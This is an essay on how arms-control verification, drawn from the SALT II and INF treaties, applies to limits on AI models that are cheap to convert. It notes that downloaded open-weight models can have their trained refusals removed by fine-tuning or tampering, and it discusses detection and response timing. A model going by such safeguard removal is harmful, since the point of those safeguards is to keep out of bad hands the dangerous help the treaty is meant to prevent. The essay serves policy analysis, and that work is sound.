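# Verifying limits on AI models that are cheap to convert: what strategic arms treaties show

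## Systems that can be converted between allowed and forbidden uses

Verification in arms control means checking that the parties to an agreement keep within its limits. Much of this is counting, which works badly when an object that the agreement allows differs only a little from one that it forbids. For example, a rule could allow a heavy bomber that carries only conventional weapons, but the bomber may need only some extra equipment to carry nuclear ones. A rule could also allow an AI model that its developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. If the developer puts that model on the internet for anyone to download, a person who has the file can train the refusals away and end up with a model that the rule was meant to prevent.

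A bomber or model is a convertible system if it has a permitted role and its holder can change it to serve a forbidden one. Its conversion cost is the money, time, skill and equipment needed to make the change. The US Air Force said that restoring the nuclear role of some of its B-52 bombers would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*).

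Breakout is a rapid move from the permitted state to the forbidden one, openly or in secret. Breakout time is how long that move takes from the most advanced position the agreement permits, because a careful verifier has to assume that the other side is already at the limit. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made breakout time a design target, and the essay *AI breakout time*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, proposes the same for a pause in AI development. Its rule would forbid the dangerous level of capability and any level from which a skilled, well-funded team could reach it before being caught. The essay proposes an estimated breakout time of two to three years, in the hope that the true figure is at least one year. The margin is wide because existing models help to build their successors, so progress speeds up as it nears the dangerous level.

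States watch for breakout through national technical means, which are their own monitoring from outside, chiefly by satellite, and through on-site inspection, in which inspectors count, measure and open things up. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes some American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia that relied on satellites (and presumably spies) alone, and others under which each side also declared its weapons and let inspectors check the declarations. Inspections work best at known sites. Baker recounts that an earlier, weaker form of today's international system for inspecting civil nuclear programmes concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. This weakness matters a good deal for AI because an altered copy of a model is a file that may sit on an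 undeclared disk, and satellites can't photograph it as they can a bomber.

### How a downloaded model changes

A modern AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and change them. The developer usually withholds the training code and data, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-weight" rather than the looser "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards.

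A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. (Nuclear inspectors use the same word for their own inspection measures.) Developers train some safeguards into the weights, such as the refusals above, and place others around the model, such as a filter on the company's servers that screens questions and answers. That filter doesn't cover a copy running on someone else's computer, so an open-weight model's protection is mostly in its weights, where the people it is meant to restrain can alter it.

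Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data. It is routine and mostly useful. For example, people fine-tune models to write medical notes or to handle a minority language. Tampering is changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or to restore a capability that the developer withheld, and fine-tuning is one common way to do it. Bengio and colleagues use "tampering" only for secret interference during a system's development, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) applies it to changes made after training, which are the changes that convert a permitted model into a forbidden one. Because people fine-tune models for both legitimate and harmful purposes, evidence that a model has been fine-tuned proves very little. Conversion can also happen by accident, which is unlikely with a nuclear-capable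 bomber. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless and widely used data can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it.

Tool access means connecting a model to search, code execution or other software that extends what it can do. Engineers call the model together with the software around it an AI system. Tool access changes the system but not the model's weights.

Conversion can still be difficult for the largest open-weight models, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced actors account for most of the risk at that size. But a model has to be converted only once, because the converted copy can spread and later users can download it instead of converting the model themselves.

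### Present state, potential and use

A verifier may want to know what a system is now (its present state), what it could become (its potential), or what people are doing with it (its use). Evidence about one may be nearly useless for judging the others. For example, a conventional bomber may carry no nuclear equipment and spend the whole year flying conventional exercises, even though a workshop could install that equipment in a few weeks.

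The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, describes procedures for all three in its safeguards glossary. To verify present state, inspectors check the nuclear material at a plant against the operator's accounts and the building against its declared design. To assess potential, the agency uses acquisition path analysis, which identifies the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. The glossary covers use under the term "misuse", and gives the example of operators secretly irradiating uranium to make plutonium in a reactor under inspection, without rebuilding the reactor.

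For AI models, present state is easier to check than potential or use. Testers ask the model dangerous questions and record its answers. For an open-weight model, the result may hold only until somebody fine-tunes it, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a test of potential, a worst-case assessment of such models after malicious fine-tuning. The same document notes that nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate the worst case. Use is even harder to check, because a developer that has published its weights can no longer observe who runs them or trace misuse back to its source. The danger can also grow without any conversion. Tse and colleagues observe that a change in a model's surroundings, such as the domain in which people deploy it or the oversight there, can significantly alter the risk while its capabilities stay the same.

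A strict limit on a system's potential uses would forbid many systems that the parties want to keep, because the features that make a system useful also give it that potential. A bomber's range and payload serve both of its roles, and a model that can learn medical note-taking from a little new data can learn other things in the same way. A limit on a system's present state would allow them, but its usefulness depends on how quickly that state can change.

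### The timing condition

Let *C* be the conversion time, from the first forbidden step to a working forbidden capability. Let *D* be the detection time, from that same first step until the other side knows about it, and *R* the response time, from knowing about it to having an effective answer in place. A limit on present state protects the parties only if

*D* + *R* < *C*

or, in words, if detection time plus response time is shorter than conversion time.

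*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two countries that pause AI development together. In the model, the leading country must be able to detect a secret advance by the trailing country and restart its own programme before the trailing country catches up. Gan cites an American assessment of START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. Judging how much a violation matters can take months, and this step is easy to overlook.

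The IAEA has long planned its inspections on this principle. It estimates that turning plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components takes 7 to 10 days, that starting from spent fuel takes one to three months, and that starting from low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months. These estimates assume that every necessary plant is already built, the processes are tested and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are finished. The agency measures the time needed to convert a "significant quantity" of material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. A few grams would not start a crisis, and one converted bomber might not either, so for aircraft the relevant *C* is probably the time needed to convert a good part of a fleet. For software, it is the time needed to convert a single copy, because more copies can then be made at almost no cost.

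An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. Suppose that a conversion takes twelve months. Inspectors visit every six months, never miss a violation and need one month to analyse what they find. The other side then needs four months to respond. If a cheating party starts converting the day after a visit, detection takes 6 + 1 = 7 months and the response takes 4, for a total of 11 months, which is just within the 12. If the conversion took one day instead, detection and response would still take 11 months, so the response would be complete almost 11 months after the conversion.

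| Inspectors visit | Detection plus response, at worst | If conversion takes 12 months | If conversion takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| every 12 months | 17 months | 5 months too late | about 17 months too late |
| every 6 months | 11 months | 1 month to spare | about 11 months too late |
| every month | 6 months | 6 months to spare | about 6 months too late |
| all the time | 5 months | 7 months to spare | about 5 months too late |

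More frequent inspection shortens only the wait for the next visit. If *I* is the interval between visits and *A* the time for analysis, detection takes at most *D* = *I* + *A*, and the condition becomes *I* < *C* − *A* − *R*. For the twelve-month conversion, the right-hand side is 12 − 1 − 4 = 7, so any interval under seven months is short enough. For the one-day conversion, it is about minus five months, so no inspection schedule can meet the condition. Even continuous inspection with instant analysis would fail, because the government would still take four months to act.

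Inspectors sometimes miss violations, and here too more frequent visits help only with the slow conversion. Suppose each visit has an even chance of catching the violation. Visits every six months give inspectors one chance to catch the slow conversion in time. Monthly visits give them six, and the probability of missing it every time is 1 in 64. With the one-day conversion, inspectors get no useful visit on any schedule.

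A treaty can deter cheating without catching every attempt. Gan calculates that with twelve months in which to answer a secret advance, a 32 percent chance of detecting it in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, although 68 percent of attempts would still succeed. The payoffs behind these figures are assumptions, not estimates. The window for an answer is the catch-up time minus the time needed to respond. The monitoring effort that deterrence requires is inversely proportional to this window, so halving the window doubles the effort, and if there is no window, no amount of monitoring deters cheating.

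*C* can also change after the parties sign. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months for a programme that starts when the pause begins, 8.61 months for one that starts a year later and 5.74 months for one that starts after two years. A treaty designed to ensure detection within ten months would therefore be adequate at first, but within a year detection could come too late, even if both sides had complied fully until then.

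If inspection cannot make up for fast conversion, the remaining options are to slow the conversion or speed up the response. A quick response is realistic for some AI models. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off a user or update the model for everyone at once, so it can tolerate short conversion times as long as it reacts faster still. It loses this ability if it publishes the weights. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues stress that no one can recall the copies already downloaded. Withdrawing the model is then impossible, and *R* has to refer to another response, such as strengthening defences against the harm.

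### Secret conversion and open conversion

The analysis so far assumes that the state cheats in secret. A state can also convert openly once the treaty has expired or the state has lawfully withdrawn. Nobody then has to detect the conversion, so *D* drops out, and if the treaty requires notice of length *N*, the condition becomes *R* < *N* + *C*. The earlier example of a one-day conversion and a four-month response, which failed by five months when the state cheated in secret, passes by one day with four months' notice.

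Four months is a fairly short notice period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) places it at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements, and adds that builders have completed a frontier AI data centre in about the same time. It also points out that if an agreement has a fixed expiry date, developers who are confident that nobody will renew it can spend its last months preparing to expand. Such preparation shortens *C* in advance. Inspectors may see all of it and have no grounds to object, as long as nothing crosses the limit.

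Better monitoring adds little protection against open conversion. The danger depends on how many convertible systems each side holds on the treaty's last day, how fast it can convert them, and whether the other side can match it. Each party therefore has a reason to keep convertible systems as insurance, but those systems worry the other party while the treaty is in force. The difference between secret and open conversion shrinks near the end of an agreement. Gan counts a country as exposed to a secret advance only until the pause is due to end, because after that date the country is free to restart whether or not it has detected one.

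Notice periods bind governments, but a private person can tamper with a downloaded model and publish the result without notice, converting it for everyone who downloads the new copy.

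## SALT II: visible differences and counting by type

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had frozen the number of missile launchers in 1972 but had not limited bombers. SALT II set one combined limit on three kinds of long-range weapon: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. Some of these closely resembled weapons that the treaty limited less or not at all. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection, so the negotiators needed rules for telling such weapons apart that each side could check from a distance.

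SALT II allowed each side 2,400 launchers and bombers at first, falling to 2,250 during 1981. It also set three lower ceilings within that total, covering missiles with several independently aimed warheads (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs) and bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead. The table compares the ceilings with the forces the two governments declared on the day of signing, using totals calculated from the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

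| What counted | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers of missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers of missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers of ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 weapons to reach 2,250, and the United States 33. Both had room to grow under the lower ceilings. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes the treaty's limits on MIRVs as only moderate.

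### Verification from a distance

Each government was to check the other by national technical means. Both promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or conceal anything to defeat it. Among other things, the agreed statements to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) barred both sides from building shelters over missile silos, or encrypting the radio data from a test missile, if doing so impeded verification. The two governments also exchanged figures on their forces, but the United States did not rely on these for verification, according to a history of the talks by the Federation of American Scientists.

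Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University assessed the American monitoring system in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). They reported that the newest satellites could approach a resolution of six inches to a foot from 100 miles up, and that radars, ships and aircraft tracked Soviet test missiles in flight. They judged the system by whether it could deter significant violations, and conceded that the Soviet Union might hide 100 extra ICBMs. They argued that a secret new weapon would have to go through development, testing, production and deployment undetected. If monitors had only an even chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent.

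This argument is much weaker for a convertible system. A party that converts a permitted weapon has already developed and built it in the open, and may have tested it too. If the party only has to hide the last stage, the same assumption gives it a 50 percent chance of success. The treaty's rules on bombers and MIRVs dealt with this by making the last stage easier to see, or by counting the weapon as converted before anyone had converted it.

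The limits of satellites also determined what the treaty counted. Sloss (1978), in *SALT Two*, an assessment of the outline the two governments agreed in 1974, favoured counting silos because missiles are much easier to hide. Critics thought this left a gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* includes a warning that counting launchers almost invited breakout, and describes a Soviet exercise in reloading the silos of the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. The treaty addressed this by banning rapid-reload systems and the storage of spare missiles at launch sites.

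### Functionally related observable differences

By default, SALT II counted every aircraft of a listed type as a heavy bomber, whatever its owner used it for. The listed types were the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. Under the Fourth Agreed Statement to Article II(3), an aircraft of one of these types was exempt only if it had functionally related observable differences, meaning visible features indicating that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission.

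The difference had to be verifiable by the other side's national technical means, and it had to relate to what the aircraft could do. Removing the bomb-release wiring would have failed the first requirement because satellites could not detect it, and painting a stripe on the tail would have failed the second. Removing the bomb-bay doors and plating over the opening would probably have met both. The owner had to make the change, and until it did, the other side could keep counting the aircraft without having to prove anything about its use. The same standard applied when a party wanted to convert a heavy bomber to another role and remove it from the count.

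The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, called Bisons in the West, as tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight. John Behuncik, a critic of the emerging treaty, warned in the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) that the Soviet Union could add to its bomber force by reconfiguring these tankers. Thirty-one more bombers would have added about a fifth to the 156 that the Soviet Union declared. The two sides agreed that the Soviet Union would give all 31 tankers functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but they did not specify what the differences should be.

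The parties did not apply the standard to every aircraft. The Tupolev-142 was an anti-submarine version of the Tupolev-95, so it was an obvious candidate for the same treatment as the tankers. Instead, the parties agreed that in its configuration at the time it was a different type of aircraft, and that this set no precedent.

A functionally related difference is possible only if the forbidden mission depends on a feature large enough to photograph, and the owner cannot restore that feature quickly and out of sight. If both requirements are met, the change makes the timing condition easier to satisfy, because conversion takes longer and satellites can detect it. The requirements can plausibly be met for a bomber that drops bombs through doors in its belly. They are harder to meet when the mission depends on equipment inside the aircraft or on its range.

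### The B-52s with cruise missiles

The United States planned to put cruise missiles on part of its B-52 fleet. All B-52s already counted towards the main total, but the 1,320 ceiling covered only launchers of missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. If equipping one B-52 had made the whole type count towards that ceiling, the United States would have had to add nearly all of its 573 heavy bombers to its 1,046 launchers of missiles with MIRVs. The total would have been about 1,620, some 300 over the limit.

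Functionally related differences would have been little help. The United States would have had to show that its B-52s without cruise missiles could not carry them, even though a workshop could probably have fitted any of these aircraft to do so. The Fourth Agreed Statement therefore made an exception for heavy bomber types already in service. Bombers of these types without cruise missiles only had to be distinguishable from those with them by externally observable differences, which did not have to be related to function.

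According to the aviation site AirVectors, the US Air Force equipped 98 B-52Gs with cruise missiles from 1982, six on a pylon under each wing. It also fitted these aircraft with strakelets, small extensions at the front of the wing root, so that satellites could recognise them as cruise missile carriers. The later B-52H did not need strakelets because the Air Force equipped the whole B-52H fleet for cruise missiles, and the model's engines already distinguished it from the B-52G.

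A strakelet was essentially a label. A B-52G did not need one to carry missiles, so a dishonest owner could have put missiles on an unmarked aircraft. To guard against this, monitors had to rely on other evidence, such as the pylons under the wings and the traffic in and out of workshops. Under Article VI, a bomber began to count towards the 1,320 limit when it left the shop where it was converted, which gave monitors a specific place and event to watch. Milburn and Watman expected the United States to notice if Soviet bombers flew to central facilities for conversion. They added that carrying cruise missiles internally would require visible changes to the bomb-bay doors.

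A label of this kind is cheap, and it lets a party keep most of a fleet outside a ceiling. But it needs an owner who applies it honestly and a second source of evidence in case the owner does not. (For the cruise missiles themselves the treaty drew no line between nuclear and conventional versions, which look alike from outside.)

### Counting MIRVs by type

Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, and some Soviet missiles came in both single-warhead and multiple-warhead versions. SALT II therefore counted missiles by type. If either side had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs, even if the type had also flown with a single warhead. Similarly, once a launcher had contained or fired a missile with MIRVs, all launchers of that type counted as launchers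 of MIRVed missiles, except those used only for tests and training.

For each type of missile *t*, let *N* be the number of launchers and *w* the largest number of independently aimed warheads with which the type has flown. The number counted under the MIRV ceiling is then

*M* = the sum of *N* over all types with *w* ≥ 2

The formula does not include the number of warheads the missiles actually carry. If a party secretly replaced single warheads with several on a missile type that had been tested with multiple warheads, it would gain nothing under the ceiling, because all launchers of that type already counted. To enforce the ceiling, the verifier therefore no longer needed to detect such replacements, however quickly they could be made.

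The verifier had to detect tests. Milburn and Watman argued that this was realistic because a missile behaves differently when its warheads change, and small errors become large ones over intercontinental distances. They thought a military would want ten to thirty tests before it relied on a missile. A government could deploy an untested version, but it would be relying on a weapon that might not work. A type rule is much weaker where a party can test in private, as a developer can with an AI model on its own computers.

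The rule also needed an agreed boundary between types. Otherwise a party could test a missile with several warheads, declare it a new type and leave the rest of its force uncounted. The treaty gave an exact definition for its separate ban on new types of ICBM. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant, or if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of its payload) differed by more than five percent.

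Tests also set the permitted number of warheads. Neither side could deploy an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than that type had carried in any test by 1 May 1979. The limit for the SS-18, for example, was ten. To stop either side from practising with a larger number, the negotiators counted each manoeuvre a missile made to aim and release a warhead, whether or not it released one.

This arrangement worked less well for the American Minuteman III. The United States had tested it with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, a difference of 2,200 warheads across 550 launchers. Monitoring tests offered little protection because the seven-warhead tests had already happened. The United States promised not to test or deploy the missile with more than three, but a satellite could not have checked how many warheads were under the nose cones. Upload, which means putting warheads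 back on a missile that carries fewer than it can hold, became more pressing when later treaties counted the warheads actually deployed.

#### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The launcher rule had its hardest test at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine. An American intelligence estimate in the document archive The Black Vault put 120 launchers for the SS-11, an older missile without MIRVs, at the two fields in October 1972. By late September 1976 the fields had 180 launchers, all of the kind that American analysts associated with the SS-19, which could carry six warheads. Some held SS-19s and others still held SS-11s, Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, and intelligence had no hard evidence of how many held each.

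Soviet negotiators had just said that they could count all launchers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 under the MIRV ceiling. They wanted an exception for the two fields because, they said, most of the launchers there held missiles without MIRVs. The final treaty still counted every ICBM launcher in both fields toward the ceiling, whatever missile it held. By the Soviet account of 1976, that included more than 90 launchers that did not yet hold missiles with MIRVs.

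The Soviet Union could accept this. The 180 launchers took up about a fifth of the 820 allowed for ICBMs with MIRVs, and the Soviet declaration at signing, which presumably included them, was only 608. The Soviet Union could also replace the SS-11s with SS-19s later without changing its count. A type rule overcounts by design, so it is easiest to accept when the ceiling is high. Under a ceiling near 500, counting the same 90 launchers would have been a serious sacrifice. To avoid the problem in silos that either side built or converted later, the treaty required visible design differences between those for missiles with MIRVs and those for missiles without.

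#### The missile with a missing stage

The SS-20, a Soviet intermediate-range missile, required a different solution. Milburn and Watman explain that it consisted of the first two stages of the SS-16, a three-stage ICBM, and used an identical mobile launcher. If the Soviet Union had stockpiled third stages, it could have turned many SS-20s into ICBMs at short notice. A visible difference on the launcher would not have helped, because the third stages could have been stored in any warehouse.

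The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and specifically not to produce its third stage. It gave up a weapon that the treaty would otherwise have counted like any other ICBM, to make the SS-20 less ambiguous. Monitors could look for production or tests of the banned missile instead of examining each SS-20. Milburn and Watman considered a secret stockpile very unlikely, because the SS-16's most recent tests had all failed and the Soviet Union would have been relying on a missile with no record of success. Such a ban is practical when one side can do without the more dangerous version, and this one would have been much harder to agree on if the SS-16 had been successful.

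### The Backfire dispute

The longest argument about a convertible weapon was about the Tupolev-22M, a swing-wing bomber that NATO called the Backfire. The Soviet Union described it as a medium bomber, and it was clearly suited to attacks on Europe and ships. Many Americans believed it could also reach the United States, in which case it should have counted toward the 2,400 total.

Range is difficult to judge from a photograph because it depends on altitude, speed, payload and the base the aircraft flies from. Croker (1980), in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, gives an early American estimate of 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles at high altitude and subsonic speed, which would be enough for intercontinental flight. The first version of the bomber fell short of this, and a redesigned one did better. Behuncik cites later studies with results between 3,500 and 6,000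 miles. Croker recounts that the disagreement between the Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency convinced the chief American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, that his side had a weak argument.

The Backfire had a probe for refuelling in the air, which could have made the dispute over its unrefuelled range unimportant. But the figures Washington first sent its delegation left refuelling out. American strategic bombers depended heavily on tankers, and Washington did not want its tanker fleet brought into the talks, so its negotiators had to do without one of the better arguments for counting the Backfire.

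President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the 2,400 total at Vladivostok in November 1974. Afterwards Kissinger told reporters that neither the Backfire nor the American FB-111, a smaller bomber, would count as heavy. Senator Henry Jackson objected and wanted about 50 Backfires included. In February 1975 the Soviet delegation presented a draft treaty that left out the Backfire, and by March the Americans had a draft that listed it as a heavy bomber. In 1977 the Carter administration offered a main proposal and an alternative that would have left the Backfire question to a later treaty. The Soviet Union rejected both.

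The settlement was a written statement that Brezhnev handed to Carter on 16 June 1979, two days before the signing. In it the Soviet Union called the Backfire a medium-range bomber and promised not to increase its radius of action enough to strike the United States, or to give it that ability in any other way, including refuelling in flight. It also promised not to raise the production rate, which Brezhnev confirmed would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments and regarded them as essential to the treaty's obligations.

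#### The critics and the reply

Behuncik had argued against such an arrangement a year earlier, when reports of it first appeared. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, as saying that Backfires could reach virtually the whole United States on one-way flights and land in third countries, without refuelling or using Arctic bases. Behuncik argued that flying one way did not disqualify the Backfire as a strategic bomber, because American B-52 crews also planned to land overseas after their missions. He also pointed to reports of a new Soviet tanker based on the Il-76 transport, which would make the arguments over range irrelevant. Some officials, mainly in the Defense Department, thought that a letter lacked the force of a treaty and would leave the United States with little recourse if the Soviet Union broke its word. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted the Backfire included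 in the totals when the treaty reached the Senate, according to *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*.

The administration defended the omission partly as a trade. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told senators that a series of compromises had removed both the Backfire and American nuclear weapons based in Europe from the treaty, according to The Washington Post's *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*. The American weapons could reach Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union had wanted to count them since the first round of talks. Officials in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency maintained that a Brezhnev letter would amount to a formal agreement, and that the Soviet Union would respect it to avoid endangering the treaty. Carter's reply at Vienna strengthened this argument by tying the letter to the treaty's obligations.

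It was still unclear whether anyone could verify the assurance. Milburn and Watman, who supported the treaty, conceded that skilful camouflage could probably hide changes that increased the aircraft's range. According to Croker, the Defense Department judged that extra fuel tanks could be added fairly quickly. Refuelling was easier to monitor because crews need a lot of practice to do it reliably, and practice flights produce radio traffic and other signals. Production and basing were easier still to monitor. Milburn and Watman therefore thought the production cap compensated for the weak monitoring of range.

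A cap on the number of convertible systems makes sense when conversion is too quick and too well hidden for a response to come in time, because it at least limits the damage. The Backfire cap was loose, however. Thirty a year from the signing to the treaty's expiry at the end of 1985 would have allowed about 195 more aircraft, which is more than the 156 heavy bombers that the Soviet Union declared. The critics had good reason to doubt that this was much of a restriction. They wanted to count every Backfire, which would have removed the need to verify its range. But the Soviet Union would then have had to scrap other weapons to make room, and Johnson had concluded by 1975 that it would not agree.

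### Observance without ratification

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering it, and the United States never ratified it. Each government said it would comply as long as the other did, and President Ronald Reagan continued this policy in 1982. The Air Force was therefore putting strakelets on its B-52Gs under a treaty that had not entered into force. But the six-month deadline for the Soviet tankers ran from entry into force, so it never arrived.

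In 1984 and 1985 Reagan declared that the Soviet Union had violated its political commitment to observe the treaty, but he kept the American policy of restraint. On 26 May 1986 he announced that future decisions about American strategic forces would depend on the Soviet threat rather than the SALT limits. That November the United States exceeded the 1,320 ceiling by putting another B-52 with cruise missiles into service. Even if both sides had ratified the treaty, it would have expired eleven months earlier. The United States exceeded the ceiling openly, with a type of aircraft the Soviet Union could recognise and count from space.

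## The INF Treaty and sea-launched cruise missiles: versions that look alike

SALT II limited the bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles, and satellites could recognise those bombers by features such as strakelets. A missile in a warehouse or aboard a ship is much harder for a satellite to recognise. The American Tomahawk was 20 feet 3 inches long and 21 inches wide, small enough for a submarine's torpedo tube. Huisken (1980) explains in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* that nobody can reliably deduce a cruise missile's range or warhead from its exterior, its test flights or the platform that carries it.

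The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technical questions, later studied the problem in *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992). It reported that nuclear and conventional versions differ mostly in the front end, which holds the warhead and guidance system. Tests reveal little about range, because a crew can end a flight early or fly the full distance around a racetrack course that satellites may miss. A type rule based on tests, like SALT II's, would therefore have worked poorly.

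The United States and the Soviet Union banned all land-based versions of these missiles within a certain range, but for sea-based versions they settled for declarations that neither side could check.

### A ban on the whole class

President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under the definitions in the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), the treaty covers a missile if it is launched from the ground, has a range within those limits and is meant to deliver a weapon of any kind. Despite the treaty's name, the definitions do not mention nuclear warheads.

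The rules for destroying the missiles followed the same approach. Each side could first remove and keep the nuclear device and guidance parts. Inspectors then watched workers cut each American cruise missile lengthwise, sever its wings and tail, and crush its front section. The treaty counted the bare airframe of a cruise missile as a complete missile, and likewise the longest stage of a ballistic missile stored in pieces. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

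Because the permitted number was zero, inspectors no longer had to tell nuclear and conventional versions apart. If a treaty allows 300 conventional missiles and no nuclear ones, an inspector who finds a missile has to establish which kind of warhead it carries, and the warhead may be changed after the inspector leaves. Under the INF Treaty, any missile of a banned type outside the agreed elimination process was a violation, whatever it carried.

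The treaty also eliminated the launchers and much of the supporting equipment, and each side had to close its missile bases or notify the other before putting them to a different use. A party that wanted nuclear cruise missiles on land again could not simply change the warheads on a conventional force. It would have had to build missiles and launchers and train crews, which takes much longer and gives the other side more to notice. In terms of the timing condition, the ban lengthened conversion time and probably shortened detection time as well. OTA judged that it had greatly eased the monitoring of ground-launched cruise missiles, even though their production has no bottleneck that inspectors can watch. (It added that Washington may have tolerated some uncertainty because these Soviet missiles could not threaten the American homeland.)

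The drawback was that both countries gave up conventional land-based missiles at these ranges. In 1987 this was a fairly small sacrifice for the United States. The two American types then in the intermediate range, the Pershing II and a ground-launched Tomahawk, were nuclear weapons, and American ships and aircraft could still carry conventional cruise missiles. The sacrifice grew as conventional missiles became more accurate and as China, which was not a party, built its own. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced research into intermediate-range conventional ground-launched missiles, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts. The treaty allowed research but not production or flight tests.

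### The factory gate at Votkinsk

Even when a treaty bans a whole class of weapons, a permitted weapon just outside that class can look like a banned one. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, which the SALT II negotiators had already had to distinguish from an intercontinental missile, but it allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres northeast of Moscow, and was still assembling the SS-25 there.

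The SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages, and they left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the main difference was that the SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three, the second 3.07 metres long. American inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister. The treaty allowed for the SS-25 by letting each side produce one type of missile with a stage that resembled a banned stage, as long as the two stages were not interchangeable and no other stage was similar.

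Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the plant and watch its exits day and night for as long as 13 years, but they could not go inside. Every vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage had to leave through a single gate with one railway line and one road, where the inspectors could weigh and measure it. If Soviet officials declared that a large vehicle carried no such missile, the inspectors could look inside, and the officials had to prove that any big container did not hold one. If the officials declared a missile, the inspectors could weigh the canister, measure it and make an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and measure the stages.

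The openings guarded against an SS-20 being hidden in an SS-25 canister. If, for illustration, 80 missiles had left the plant each year and inspectors had opened eight canisters at random, a single hidden SS-20 would have had a 90 percent chance of getting through. If the Soviet Union had hidden ten a year, the inspectors would have had about a 67 percent chance of finding at least one in the first year and about 97 percent over three years. Random openings alone would therefore have been unlikely to expose a single missile but very likely to expose a new force of SS-20s, which was the more serious danger.

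The Americans planned to image every missile by pulling each railcar through an X-ray system called CargoScan. The treaty gave the Soviet side six months to make a permanent monitoring system possible, but the two governments did not sign an agreement on the equipment and procedures until December 1989, 18 months after the treaty entered into force. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out. Soviet officials had not yet accepted the scanner as ready for use and refused to put the car through it. The car stood in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, until 9 March, when the officials insisted on taking it away.

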